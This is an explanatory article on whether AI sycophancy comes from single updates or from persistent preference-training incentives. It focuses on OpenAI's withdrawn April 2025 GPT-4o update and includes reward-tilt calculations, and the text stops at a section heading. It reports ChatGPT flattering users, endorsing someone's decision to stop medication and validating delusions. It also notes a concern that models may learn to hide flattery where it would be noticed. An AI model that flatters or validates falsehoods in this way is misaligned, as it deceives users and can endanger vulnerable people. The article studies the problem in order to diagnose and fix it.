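# How to tell whether an AI assistant's harmful behaviour comes from one update or from persistent training incentives

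## Two explanations for the same bad behaviour

Companies often update AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and sometimes an assistant behaves worse after an update. It might start to praise poor work, agree with false statements or encourage a user's delusions. The company may have made a mistake in that update, or its training methods may push every version toward the same behaviour, which has only now become obvious. The two problems need different fixes, but they can look alike from the outside.

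### How companies build and update an assistant

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on example prompts paired with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

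The model then goes through preference-based training, where it learns to produce answers that people rate more highly. People cannot rate millions of answers by hand, so developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant's weights (the numbers inside the network) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparison pairs.

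Commercial developers seldom train an assistant on a single score. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training ChatGPT on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Because the relative weight of these signals affects how the assistant behaves, a developer can alter its manner by changing the weights alone.

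An AI assistant also has components outside the network. A system prompt, a block of instructions that the company places before every conversation, sets tone and rules. Memory carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next. Other software determines how long the model reasons before it answers and how much of the earlier conversation it receives. An update, in the broad sense, is any change to the network or these components.

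The broad sense of "update" matters because behaviour can worsen while the network stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks that its work had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, all outside the model. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it shipped a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, and on 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. Each change reached different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like one broad, uneven decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the decline at first.

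A single update to the network can contain many changes to training. OpenAI's teams test these adjustments separately, then combine them into one model for release. The GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users included new uses of feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Saying that such an update caused a behaviour identifies the release in which the behaviour appeared, but not which change, or combination of changes, produced it.

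### What counts as sycophancy

Much of the public evidence on this question concerns sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical treatment of preference-based training, notes that some works extend the word to approval-seeking that involves no factual error. OpenAI's first public statement about the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, used the looser phrase "overly flattering or agreeable".

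In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and classified sycophantic behaviours by whether the assistant defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone and omission. Open agreement with a checkable error appeared in 44 of the papers, while only one covered quietly lowering standards for a user's abilities. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. About 94% of the experts considered sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed widely about which behaviours qualified (the reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.18, where 1 would mean full agreement).

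SycEval, which tests whether a model abandons correct answers when a user objects, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic of the models it covers. ELEPHANT, which tests for validation and evasiveness in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. A developer comparing versions could therefore find that the same update made a model worse on one test and better on another, even though both measurements were correct.

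### Trigger and standing condition

An update-specific regression is a worsening in behaviour that would not have happened without one particular update. The cause might be a bug, a bad batch of training examples or a badly worded line in the system prompt. A persistent incentive is a pressure towards a behaviour that recurs in the training or selection of successive versions. The most commonly suspected source is human approval. If people rate agreeable answers slightly higher than they deserve, their ratings push every version trained on them towards agreement, and a company that chooses releases by user ratings adds to that pressure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that sycophancy increases when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers that the model could already give. Of the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% named preference learning as the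 primary cause of sycophancy.

Both explanations can hold for the same incident. Suppose a developer adds together two reward signals. On average, an approval signal scores answers that endorse a user's mistake 0.1 higher than answers that correct it, while an accuracy signal scores them 0.2 lower. With both weights at 1, the net difference, called the reward tilt, is −0.1, so training favours correction. If an update cuts the accuracy weight to 0.4, the accuracy penalty shrinks to 0.08 and the tilt becomes +0.02, so training starts to favour endorsement. The resulting surge in endorsements depended on both the approval signal's bias, which was a standing condition that the update left unchanged, and the cut in the accuracy weight, which was the trigger.

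OpenAI believed that the changes in its GPT-4o update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". If that is right, something was already pushing the model towards sycophancy before the update. But this was an early assessment, made four days after OpenAI began withdrawing the update, and OpenAI published no experiment with it that separated the possible causes.

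### An origin before preference-based training

The behaviour may also appear before the model receives any reward signal. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on each of three families of open models whose developers had released a copy, or checkpoint, after each stage of training. Sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of those after preference-based training. Preference-based training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

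A behaviour that appears before preference-based training did not necessarily come from pretraining, though. On ELEPHANT, the base models in that study scored between 41% and 53%, and the fine-tuned ones between 74% and 84%, so fine-tuning accounted for much of the behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that the origin of sycophancy depends on which behaviour one measures. Every base model they tested shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger with a poor record. But the base models mostly kept their answers when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", whereas the released models gave up more than half of the correct answers in which they had little confidence. Earlier studies had disagreed about the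 origin of sycophancy partly because some measured deference to a claim and others measured whether models dropped an answer when the user objected.

In the largest survey of this kind, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. Their results did not point to a single stage as the source of sycophancy. The models usually yielded to users before any post-training, which then increased the tendency in some models and reduced it in others. The median change in either direction was 11 percentage points on one of the main measures. In one model, OLMo 3 7B, the increase came late in pretraining, when the developers mixed in instruction-style text. A user's contrary opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict before this step and 59 points more likely after it.

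These results are evidence against the idea that preference-based training creates sycophancy where there was none. They are weaker evidence about how much sycophancy it adds in commercial assistants, because Yang and colleagues tested small models, and a sizable part of the fine-tuning data came from stronger models that had themselves undergone preference-based training. One company's training incentives can therefore influence another company's model through example answers.

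### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different forecasts, but not everywhere.

| Explanation | After a rollback | In the next versions | In rival products trained in similar ways | When developers strengthen or remove one reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in one update | Behaviour falls to its earlier level | It stays there unless developers repeat the fault | No matching rise | Little effect, unless the fault lay in that signal |
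| Persistent incentive | Hardly any fall, since the restored version has the same bias | It persists or grows until training or selection changes | Similar behaviour | Behaviour follows the weight on user approval, in any version |
| Update that released an incentive | The surge ends and the earlier level remains | New surges whenever a counterweight weakens | Similar background level, with surges at other times | Weakening the counterweight alone reproduces the surge |
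| Origin in pretraining or fine-tuning data | Hardly any fall if both versions share that data | It persists while developers reuse the data | Similar behaviour where the data overlap | The level may shift, but the behaviour exists before any reward training |

A rollback should work whether the update introduced a simple fault or released an incentive that had been held in check, and only an experiment on the reward signals can cleanly distinguish the two. It is just as hard to tell from successive releases whether the behaviour comes from a persistent incentive or began early in training.

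A matching average score between rival assistants is weak evidence of a common cause, because the assistants may still have quite different weaknesses. Huang and Cai compared models that shared a base but had different later training, and found that they yielded on different questions. For one 70-billion-parameter model, the preceding checkpoint identified the questions on which it yielded most with a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for a sibling from the same base.

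### A rollback as a test

A rollback, which withdraws an update and restores an earlier version, is somewhat like an experiment that removes one treatment. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives an assistant the same 1,000 prompts on four occasions, each prompt containing a user's mistake, and counts the answers that endorse the mistake. The rate is 10% for one version and 11% for the next. It rises to 30% after another update and returns to 11% after a rollback.

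The update accounts for 19 points, the difference between 30% and 11%. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of that difference is a little under 2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The increase from 10% to 11% is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4 points, so it is too small to show a trend.

The rollback doesn't explain the other 11 points. Subtracting one version's rate from the other's cancels the effect of anything the two share, including any incentive present in the training of both. The 11% might come from biased ratings, pretraining, or mistakes in grading the answers.

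It also doesn't show where the 19-point rise came from. The update may have introduced a new fault by including a batch of flattering example answers. Or it may have cut the weight on accuracy, as in the calculation above, and allowed a bias that had existed for years to take effect. Either explanation fits the figures of 10, 11, 30 and 11. To distinguish them, the developer would have to retrain the earlier version with the accuracy weight reduced and everything else unchanged. The rise would return only if the old bias had caused it.

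Actual rollbacks are harder to interpret than this one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when the company restored the earlier GPT-4o, it also adjusted that model's system prompt, so a comparison of ChatGPT before and after reflects both changes. The restored model may also have kept part of the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", as Fortune reported, and if the problem had built up over two updates, undoing one would leave some of it in place. Anthropic could more easily separate the effects of its three changes to Claude Code because it reversed or fixed them on separate dates. It also removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, and on one evaluation found a 3% drop that it traced to the cap on length.

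### Which repair to make

If one update caused the behaviour, rolling it back is the right remedy and a fast one. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours. The developer can then find the change that caused the problem and release the rest of the update.

A rollback only delays the problem if the cause is a persistent incentive. The restored version still has the bias, and the next one will learn from the same signals and be selected the same way. The developer has to change the training or how it chooses which version to release. If the behaviour began at an even earlier stage of training, changing the reward signals may suppress it without removing the source, which is why Yang and colleagues want developers to start with the pretraining and fine-tuning data.

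OpenAI used both kinds of repair. After the rollback, it trained its next model, GPT-5, with a sycophancy score as one of the reward signals. On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. GPT-4o was therefore still measurably sycophantic months after the bad update was removed. It is uncertain how much of GPT-5's improvement came from the new reward signal, because the two models also differed in other ways.

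## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

OpenAI published two explanations of its update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in the week it withdrew the update. The New York Times later used interviews with employees to reconstruct the decision to release it. These accounts largely agree on what happened and when, but they don't establish how much of the problem existed before the update.

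### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it in advance. Altman posted that Friday that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Users soon began to post examples of extravagant praise. When Sharon Goldman, a Fortune reporter, asked ChatGPT for comments on an outline, it called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the incident by four former US government technologists, collected more worrying reports that ChatGPT had endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. When another user described giving up medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of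 you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI acknowledged that the update also led ChatGPT to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

OpenAI's staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, gradually, to avoid causing new faults. According to Fortune, Altman said on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and would probably reach paying users later that day.

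For a short time, the system prompt seemed to be the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found a fix. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that OpenAI replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

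OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line had not caused the problem, although the comparison had seemed conclusive. Other observers pointed out that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a stopgap. An instruction can suppress a behaviour that has another cause, so even a prompt change that works is poor evidence that the old prompt was at fault.

### OpenAI's two explanations

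OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April. It wrote that it had meant to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and effective, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model's answers were supportive but insincere.

OpenAI gave a second, much more specific explanation on 2 May. Its early assessment was that the changes to feedback, memory and data, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

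OpenAI's main example was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company said that the primary reward signal, which had restrained sycophancy, had been weakened, and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

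OpenAI thought two mechanisms had operated, but did not estimate how much each contributed. The first is dilution, in which adding a new signal, even an unbiased one, reduces the influence of older ones. This has the same effect as cutting the accuracy weight in the earlier calculation. The second is bias in the new signal. Users give more thumbs-up ratings to answers that agree with them, so the model learns to produce more such answers. A developer can fix dilution by restoring the old balance of weights, but a biased signal still rewards agreement at any weight above zero.

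OpenAI's posts are also hard to reconcile on how new the thumbs ratings were. On 29 April, the company described them as part of how it ordinarily teaches its models to follow its principles. Three days later, it called the signal "additional" and said the update had introduced it. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. Both statements could be true if earlier versions had learned from the ratings in another way, such as through a reward model trained partly on them, and the April update made them a separate score. OpenAI has not said whether this happened. If the ratings had already shaped earlier versions, the April change strengthened an existing incentive, but if they were new to training, they cannot explain any sycophancy in those versions.

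The New York Times published a third account of the cause in November 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that teams met in a "war room" on the Monday, examined what had gone into the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This diagnosis is firmer than OpenAI's own, which blamed several changes and hedged about each. The teams may have had stronger evidence than the company published, or the newspaper may have reported a tentative finding without its caveats.

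### How the update passed review

OpenAI checked a new version of ChatGPT in several ways before release. Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users and answers in high-stakes situations, such as conversations about suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step the company called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, choices between paired answers and patterns of use.

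None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, prohibited it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed out that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

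They also reported how OpenAI chose this version. Engineers had trained many candidates with slightly different recipes and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version that staff came to call HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tested HH and thought it felt wrong because it pushed too hard to prolong conversations and validated the user too much. OpenAI released HH anyway because the user data was favourable, a decision it described in its second post as "the wrong call".

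The accounts differ on how clearly testers had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. The testers may have discussed the problem without formally objecting. If the employees are right, OpenAI's review did detect the fault, but the company gave the warning too little weight.

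Georgetown Law discusses the incident alongside a wider retreat from safety work at OpenAI, including departures of safety researchers during 2024 and a cut in the time and resources for safety testing, which the Financial Times reported in April 2025. This retreat might help explain a hurried or overconfident release, but not why the model flattered people. More time on the existing automated tests would have achieved little because none of them measured sycophancy.

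Users in the A/B test liked HH, while users at large complained loudly. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 disliked the flattery enough to post about it, there would be 50,000 complaints across the whole user base but only ten in a test of 100,000 people, too few to noticeably change the average. The reaction on social media and the A/B result could therefore both be accurate, but neither directly measures how often HH gave sycophantic answers.

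### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback returned hundreds of millions of people to a version released in late March, known inside OpenAI as GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, when Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had become too sycophantic, he was referring to GG as well as HH. OpenAI could have gone further back, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

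Signs of trouble appeared before HH existed. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described this as "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". GG came out at the end of that month, so some of these conversations may have been with an even earlier version.

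Serious cases of dangerous validation also continued after OpenAI rolled back HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT acting as an echo chamber for some users throughout the spring and summer. They found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises while talking to it; nine of those people went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot be used to estimate a rate for any version, because journalists found them one by one. The conversations also often ran for many hours, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. A model that is only mildly agreeable in a single answer might still do great harm over several weeks.

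There were few outside checks on the restored model. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It said the idea might be worth exploring as a metaphor, but that there was no evidence that any human being was literally divine. During the update, one user had reported that after an hour of conversation GPT-4o began insisting that the user was "a divine messenger from God". The later answer is an improvement, but it came in response to a single question rather than an hour of conversation, and HH might also have answered that question sensibly.

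Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities before leaving the company, tested ChatGPT for sycophancy himself. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (8 May 2025), he asked what such a test would have shown had OpenAI run one, and whether the rollback had solved the problem. He described his results as "extremely weird" and concluded, "We're a long way from making AI behave."

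His verdict suggests that the rollback did not simply return ChatGPT to normal. It does not show how much the rollback helped, because OpenAI had moved all GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT off HH by 2 May. It also applies to the product as a whole. OpenAI had changed the system prompt as well as the model, so GG's training may not be the only cause of odd answers in May.

### The case for a faulty update

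The timing is the best evidence that the April update was at fault. Complaints surged within two days of the rollout, and by Sunday OpenAI's staff, who could see non-public usage data and feedback, agreed that something had gone wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024. A training incentive equally strong in all of them could not by itself explain why this one provoked such a reaction.

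OpenAI also had a plausible cause for the change in behaviour. It had added a reward signal based on users' ratings, which are known to favour agreement in some cases. The teams that searched HH's components for the cause reportedly suspected the same signal. Behaviour improved after the rollback, according to OpenAI, which described the restored version's answers as "more balanced".

This evidence makes it very likely that HH was more sycophantic than GG, but the evidence about how much more is much weaker. The number of complaints depends on publicity as well as the model's behaviour. Once a few screenshots had spread, people went looking for more examples, and some wrote absurd prompts to provoke them. One user asked about a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model replied that the idea "has potential". A version can evidently be sycophantic without causing an outcry, since GG drew far less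 public anger even though Altman considered it sycophantic too.

The improvement is also hard to credit to the rollback alone, because OpenAI had changed the system prompt too. OpenAI published no measurements from the hours between the two steps, when HH was running with the new prompt. Those measurements would have given at least a rough idea of how much each step helped.

### The case for a persistent incentive

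Supporters of the other reading can start with GG. The version that OpenAI restored had the same fault in a milder form, and the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April. Independent researchers had also measured it. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in February, two months before HH, tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions and found sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases. The figure pools models from three companies and covers questions with checkable answers, so it is weak evidence of how lavishly GPT-4o praised business plans, but it shows that yielding to users was common across the industry before OpenAI made its April changes.

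The A/B result also supports this reading. User approval affected the process twice, first through the thumbs ratings used in training and again when OpenAI compared the finished candidates, and both times it favoured HH. The fault came with better ratings in the A/B test, whereas a bug that users disliked would have lowered them. A company that kept choosing versions this way could therefore expect the fault to recur.

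However, HH differed from the other candidates in several ways, and the employees' account does not separate the effects of those differences. People may have come back despite the flattery, because HH remembered more about them or gave better answers. To find out whether flattery itself brought users back, OpenAI would have needed to test two versions that differed only in how much they flattered.

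In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, but users objected so strongly that the company brought the old model back (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). Some said that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. The protest shows that a large company can face commercial pressure to keep an agreeable assistant. However, it does not show whether users missed GPT-4o's warmth or its false agreement.

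Some experts suspected a deeper cause from the start. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist who co-wrote *SycEval*, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers build and train models. Adler told her that sycophancy was a side effect of the methods companies use to make models helpful and controllable. He also warned that training a model against sycophancy might only teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". If he is right, complaints could fall after a fix because the flattery has become harder to notice.

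Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates is evidence against blaming HH alone, but it also dates the problem to the spring of 2025, whereas a constant incentive should have affected GPT-4o from the beginning. Kwon described the March emails as something new, which points to the same period. These statements fit a problem that grew over two or more updates at least as well as they fit a pressure that had always been equally strong. They also fit OpenAI's own theory that a restraint had weakened.

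OpenAI's planned repairs suggest that it did not regard HH as a one-off mistake. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would change how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. User approval would still be part of the process, with more checks, because OpenAI did not say in either post that it would stop training on thumbs ratings, and in the second it described the signal as "often useful".

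### The missing measurements

OpenAI has never published sycophancy scores for HH, GG and an earlier version of GPT-4o on the same test. Those scores would largely settle how much of the problem was new in April. The figures below are invented, and each is the share of answers that endorse a user's mistake.

| Late-2024 version | GG (March) | HH (April) | What the pattern would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
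| 10% | 10% | 40% | The April update caused nearly all of the rise, and restoring GG removed it |
| 10% | 25% | 40% | The problem built up over at least two updates, and restoring GG removed half of the rise |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | A long-standing level of sycophancy, with a surge in April on top of it |
| 38% | 39% | 40% | Little changed in April except how much people noticed |

The last pattern is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's staff and the Model Behavior team observed, but there is not enough public evidence to choose between the other three. Altman's comment favours the second, and OpenAI's long-running internal discussions give some support to the third. The sycophancy score for GPT-4o that OpenAI published alongside GPT-5 does not help distinguish them, because it is for the most recent GPT-4o at that time and OpenAI gave no comparable scores for HH or GG.

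Scores would still not show which change was responsible. OpenAI would have to publish ablations, such as a version of HH retrained without the thumbs signal and a version of GG with only that signal added. Its statement that each change looked beneficial alone is not a substitute, because its release process had no sycophancy test, so a change could look beneficial while making the model more sycophantic.

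Georgetown Law listed further omissions in July 2025. OpenAI had not disclosed which benchmarks it used to approve a release, how HH had scored on them against earlier models, or what result would have stopped the launch. It had described its fixes only in outline and had not arranged for outside verification. The size and length of the A/B test and the margin by which HH won are also unknown.

Outsiders can no longer easily fill these gaps. On 27 March 2025, OpenAI gave programmers access to the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest. The date suggests this was GG. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the company removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, the same month it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Researchers who saved answers from the spring of 2025 can still grade them, but new tests of HH or GG would need OpenAI's cooperation.

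## Why preference-based training can favour agreement in every version

Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how strongly the training of each GPT-4o version favoured agreement, but it is possible to work out when preference-based training would favour agreement at all. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia trace a bias among raters through the reward model to the finished assistant. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known kind of preference-based training.) They find that training can make agreement with false beliefs more or less common, depending on the reward.

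### From raters' choices to a reward

A user might ask whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and add, "I think the answer is Yes". The assistant can endorse this mistake or correct it. Shapira and colleagues define a model's sycophancy as its probability of endorsing the user's belief, averaged over prompts that state or imply something false.

Developers usually turn raters' comparisons into a reward with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a score. If one answer scores d higher than another, raters should prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 0.41 gives 60%. Conversely, if raters prefer the first answer with probability p, then d must be ln(p/(1 − p)), which is called the log-odds.

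For sycophancy, the relevant comparisons pair an endorsing answer with a correcting one. With unlimited data and raters who choose as the formula assumes, the reward tilt equals the log-odds that raters choose the endorsing answer, averaged over these pairs. Raters who chose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in every such pair would therefore create a tilt of about 0.41, even if all their other judgements were flawless.

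Endorsement can win a bare majority of comparisons without producing a positive tilt, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that nine in ten endorsing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so servile that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters would choose endorsement in 54% of the pairs, yet the average log-odds would be about −0.09, and the reward would favour correction. An auditor who only counted how often raters chose agreement would wrongly conclude that the reward favoured it.

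Real raters may also choose in ways that no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four possible answers in which the raters' average log-odds favoured endorsement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward tilted slightly against it (−0.07). They proved that the reward must still tilt towards endorsement if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on these pairs.

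Raters can prefer answers that agree with the user, whether the user thinks a policy works or thinks it fails, so a dataset that covers both opinions evenly can still teach a reward model to favour agreement. Raters may do this because agreement seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Given the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjectured that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from people judging answers to their own prompts. If the conjecture is right, those ratings are a riskier source of reward than comparisons by independent workers.

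### How training reweights the answers

The next stage trains the assistant to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as. The standard objective is to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model.

KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the optimisation pressure: when it is small, the assistant stays close to the starting model, and when it is large, the reward dominates. For each prompt, this objective has an exact solution:

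new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(βr) / Z,

where r is the answer's reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised form, training never produces an answer that the starting model could not have given. It only makes existing answers more or less likely.

Suppose that every answer endorsing the user's mistake scores 1, every answer correcting it scores 0, and β is 1. Endorsing answers then carry a weight of e, about 2.72, and correcting answers a weight of 1. If the starting model endorses the mistake 30% of the time, the weighted shares are 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.70 × 1 = 0.70. The trained model therefore endorses the mistake in 0.82 / 1.52, or about 54%, of its answers. If the starting model endorses it 2% of the time, the same reward raises the rate to only about 5%.

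Two versions trained on the same biased reward can therefore behave very differently. An update might leave the reward unchanged but use new example answers in fine-tuning that raise the starting rate from 2% to 30%. The final rate would then rise from 5% to 54%. Withdrawing the new examples would return the final rate to 5%, while removing the reward's bias would lower it only to 30%.

The general theorem covers any behaviour and any reward. The change in how often the behaviour occurs equals its covariance with e^(βr) across the starting model's answers, divided by Z. This covariance is positive, and the behaviour becomes more common, exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average e^(βr) than the rest.

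The condition is simpler when optimisation is weak. For small β, the change is roughly β times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward itself. For endorsement, that covariance is p(1 − p) times the reward tilt, where p is the starting rate, so endorsement rises when the tilt is positive and falls when it is negative. In the example, with p at 30% and β at 0.1, the approximation gives a rise of 2.1 percentage points, almost exactly the true figure.

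Average scores predict the effect of strong optimisation poorly, because e^(βr) magnifies the highest scores. Suppose that endorsing answers all score 1, while correcting answers score 0 nine times in ten and 3 the tenth time. The tilt is +0.7. From a starting rate of 30%, training with β at 0.5 raises endorsement to 34%, but training with β at 2 cuts it to 7%, because the few excellent corrections now dominate. Strong optimisation favours endorsement instead if a few endorsing answers score extremely well. A developer who trains harder on the same reward could therefore turn a rise in endorsement into a fall, or a fall into a rise.

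Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt and the software returns the one with the highest reward. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so a small advantage in score has the same effect as a large one. If endorsements always outrank corrections, the software returns an endorsement unless all N answers are corrections.

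Shapira and colleagues proved a corresponding theorem for this method. The change in a behaviour is N times its covariance with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. As N grows, the change depends more on the highest-scoring answers. The table applies both methods to the example in which endorsing answers score 1 and corrections score 0.

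| Endorsement by the starting model | Training, β = 0.1 | Training, β = 1 | Training, β = 2 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% | 5% | 13% | 15% |
| 30% | 32% | 54% | 76% | 94% |

### What a change in the weights can release

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses a single reward and does not discuss updates. The extension to several weighted signals goes beyond the paper, but it takes only one line of algebra. The covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances, so under weak optimisation the change in agreement is about

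β × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …),

where each w is the weight of a signal and each c is that signal's covariance with agreement.

Suppose a reward combines an accuracy signal, whose covariance with agreement is −0.04, and an approval signal, whose covariance with agreement is +0.06, with weights that add up to 1. If the starting rate of agreement is 30%, the reward tilts are about −0.19 and +0.29. When the approval signal has weight w, the combined covariance is 0.10w − 0.04, which changes sign at w = 0.4. Training therefore makes agreement slightly rarer when w is 0.3 and slightly more common when w is 0.5.

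The bias is the same in both cases, as in the earlier example of a reduced accuracy weight. It can stay hidden through many versions until an update shifts the weights. OpenAI believed this had happened in April 2025.

The same sum shows how two changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the approval signal starts with a weight of 0.25 and each change adds 0.10. With either change alone, the weight is 0.35 and training still reduces agreement, but with both it is 0.45 and training increases agreement. A sensitive test would have given some warning, because each change alone moves the sum from −0.015 to −0.005. Each change would still have passed a test that only measured whether training had made the model more sycophantic than its starting point.

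Adding a signal that is neutral about agreement has a more limited effect. If it takes weight from the other signals in equal proportion, their combined effect on agreement shrinks but keeps its sign. If training previously reduced agreement, it now reduces it less, so the new version agrees more than the previous one but no more than the model did before preference-based training. If the weak-optimisation formula holds, an update that agrees more than that starting model must contain some signal that rewards agreement. OpenAI could check for this increase by running the same sycophancy test on the April 2025 update and on the fine-tuned model it had before preference-based training.

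A constant incentive can also produce a rising trend. If a developer trains each version from the last one, with the same reward as in the earlier example and β at 1, the weights multiply with each version, and endorsement rises from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. If the developer instead starts every version from the same fine-tuned model, endorsement is 54% each time. Gradual worsening over several releases therefore doesn't prove that the incentive has grown.

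### Where real training departs from the theory

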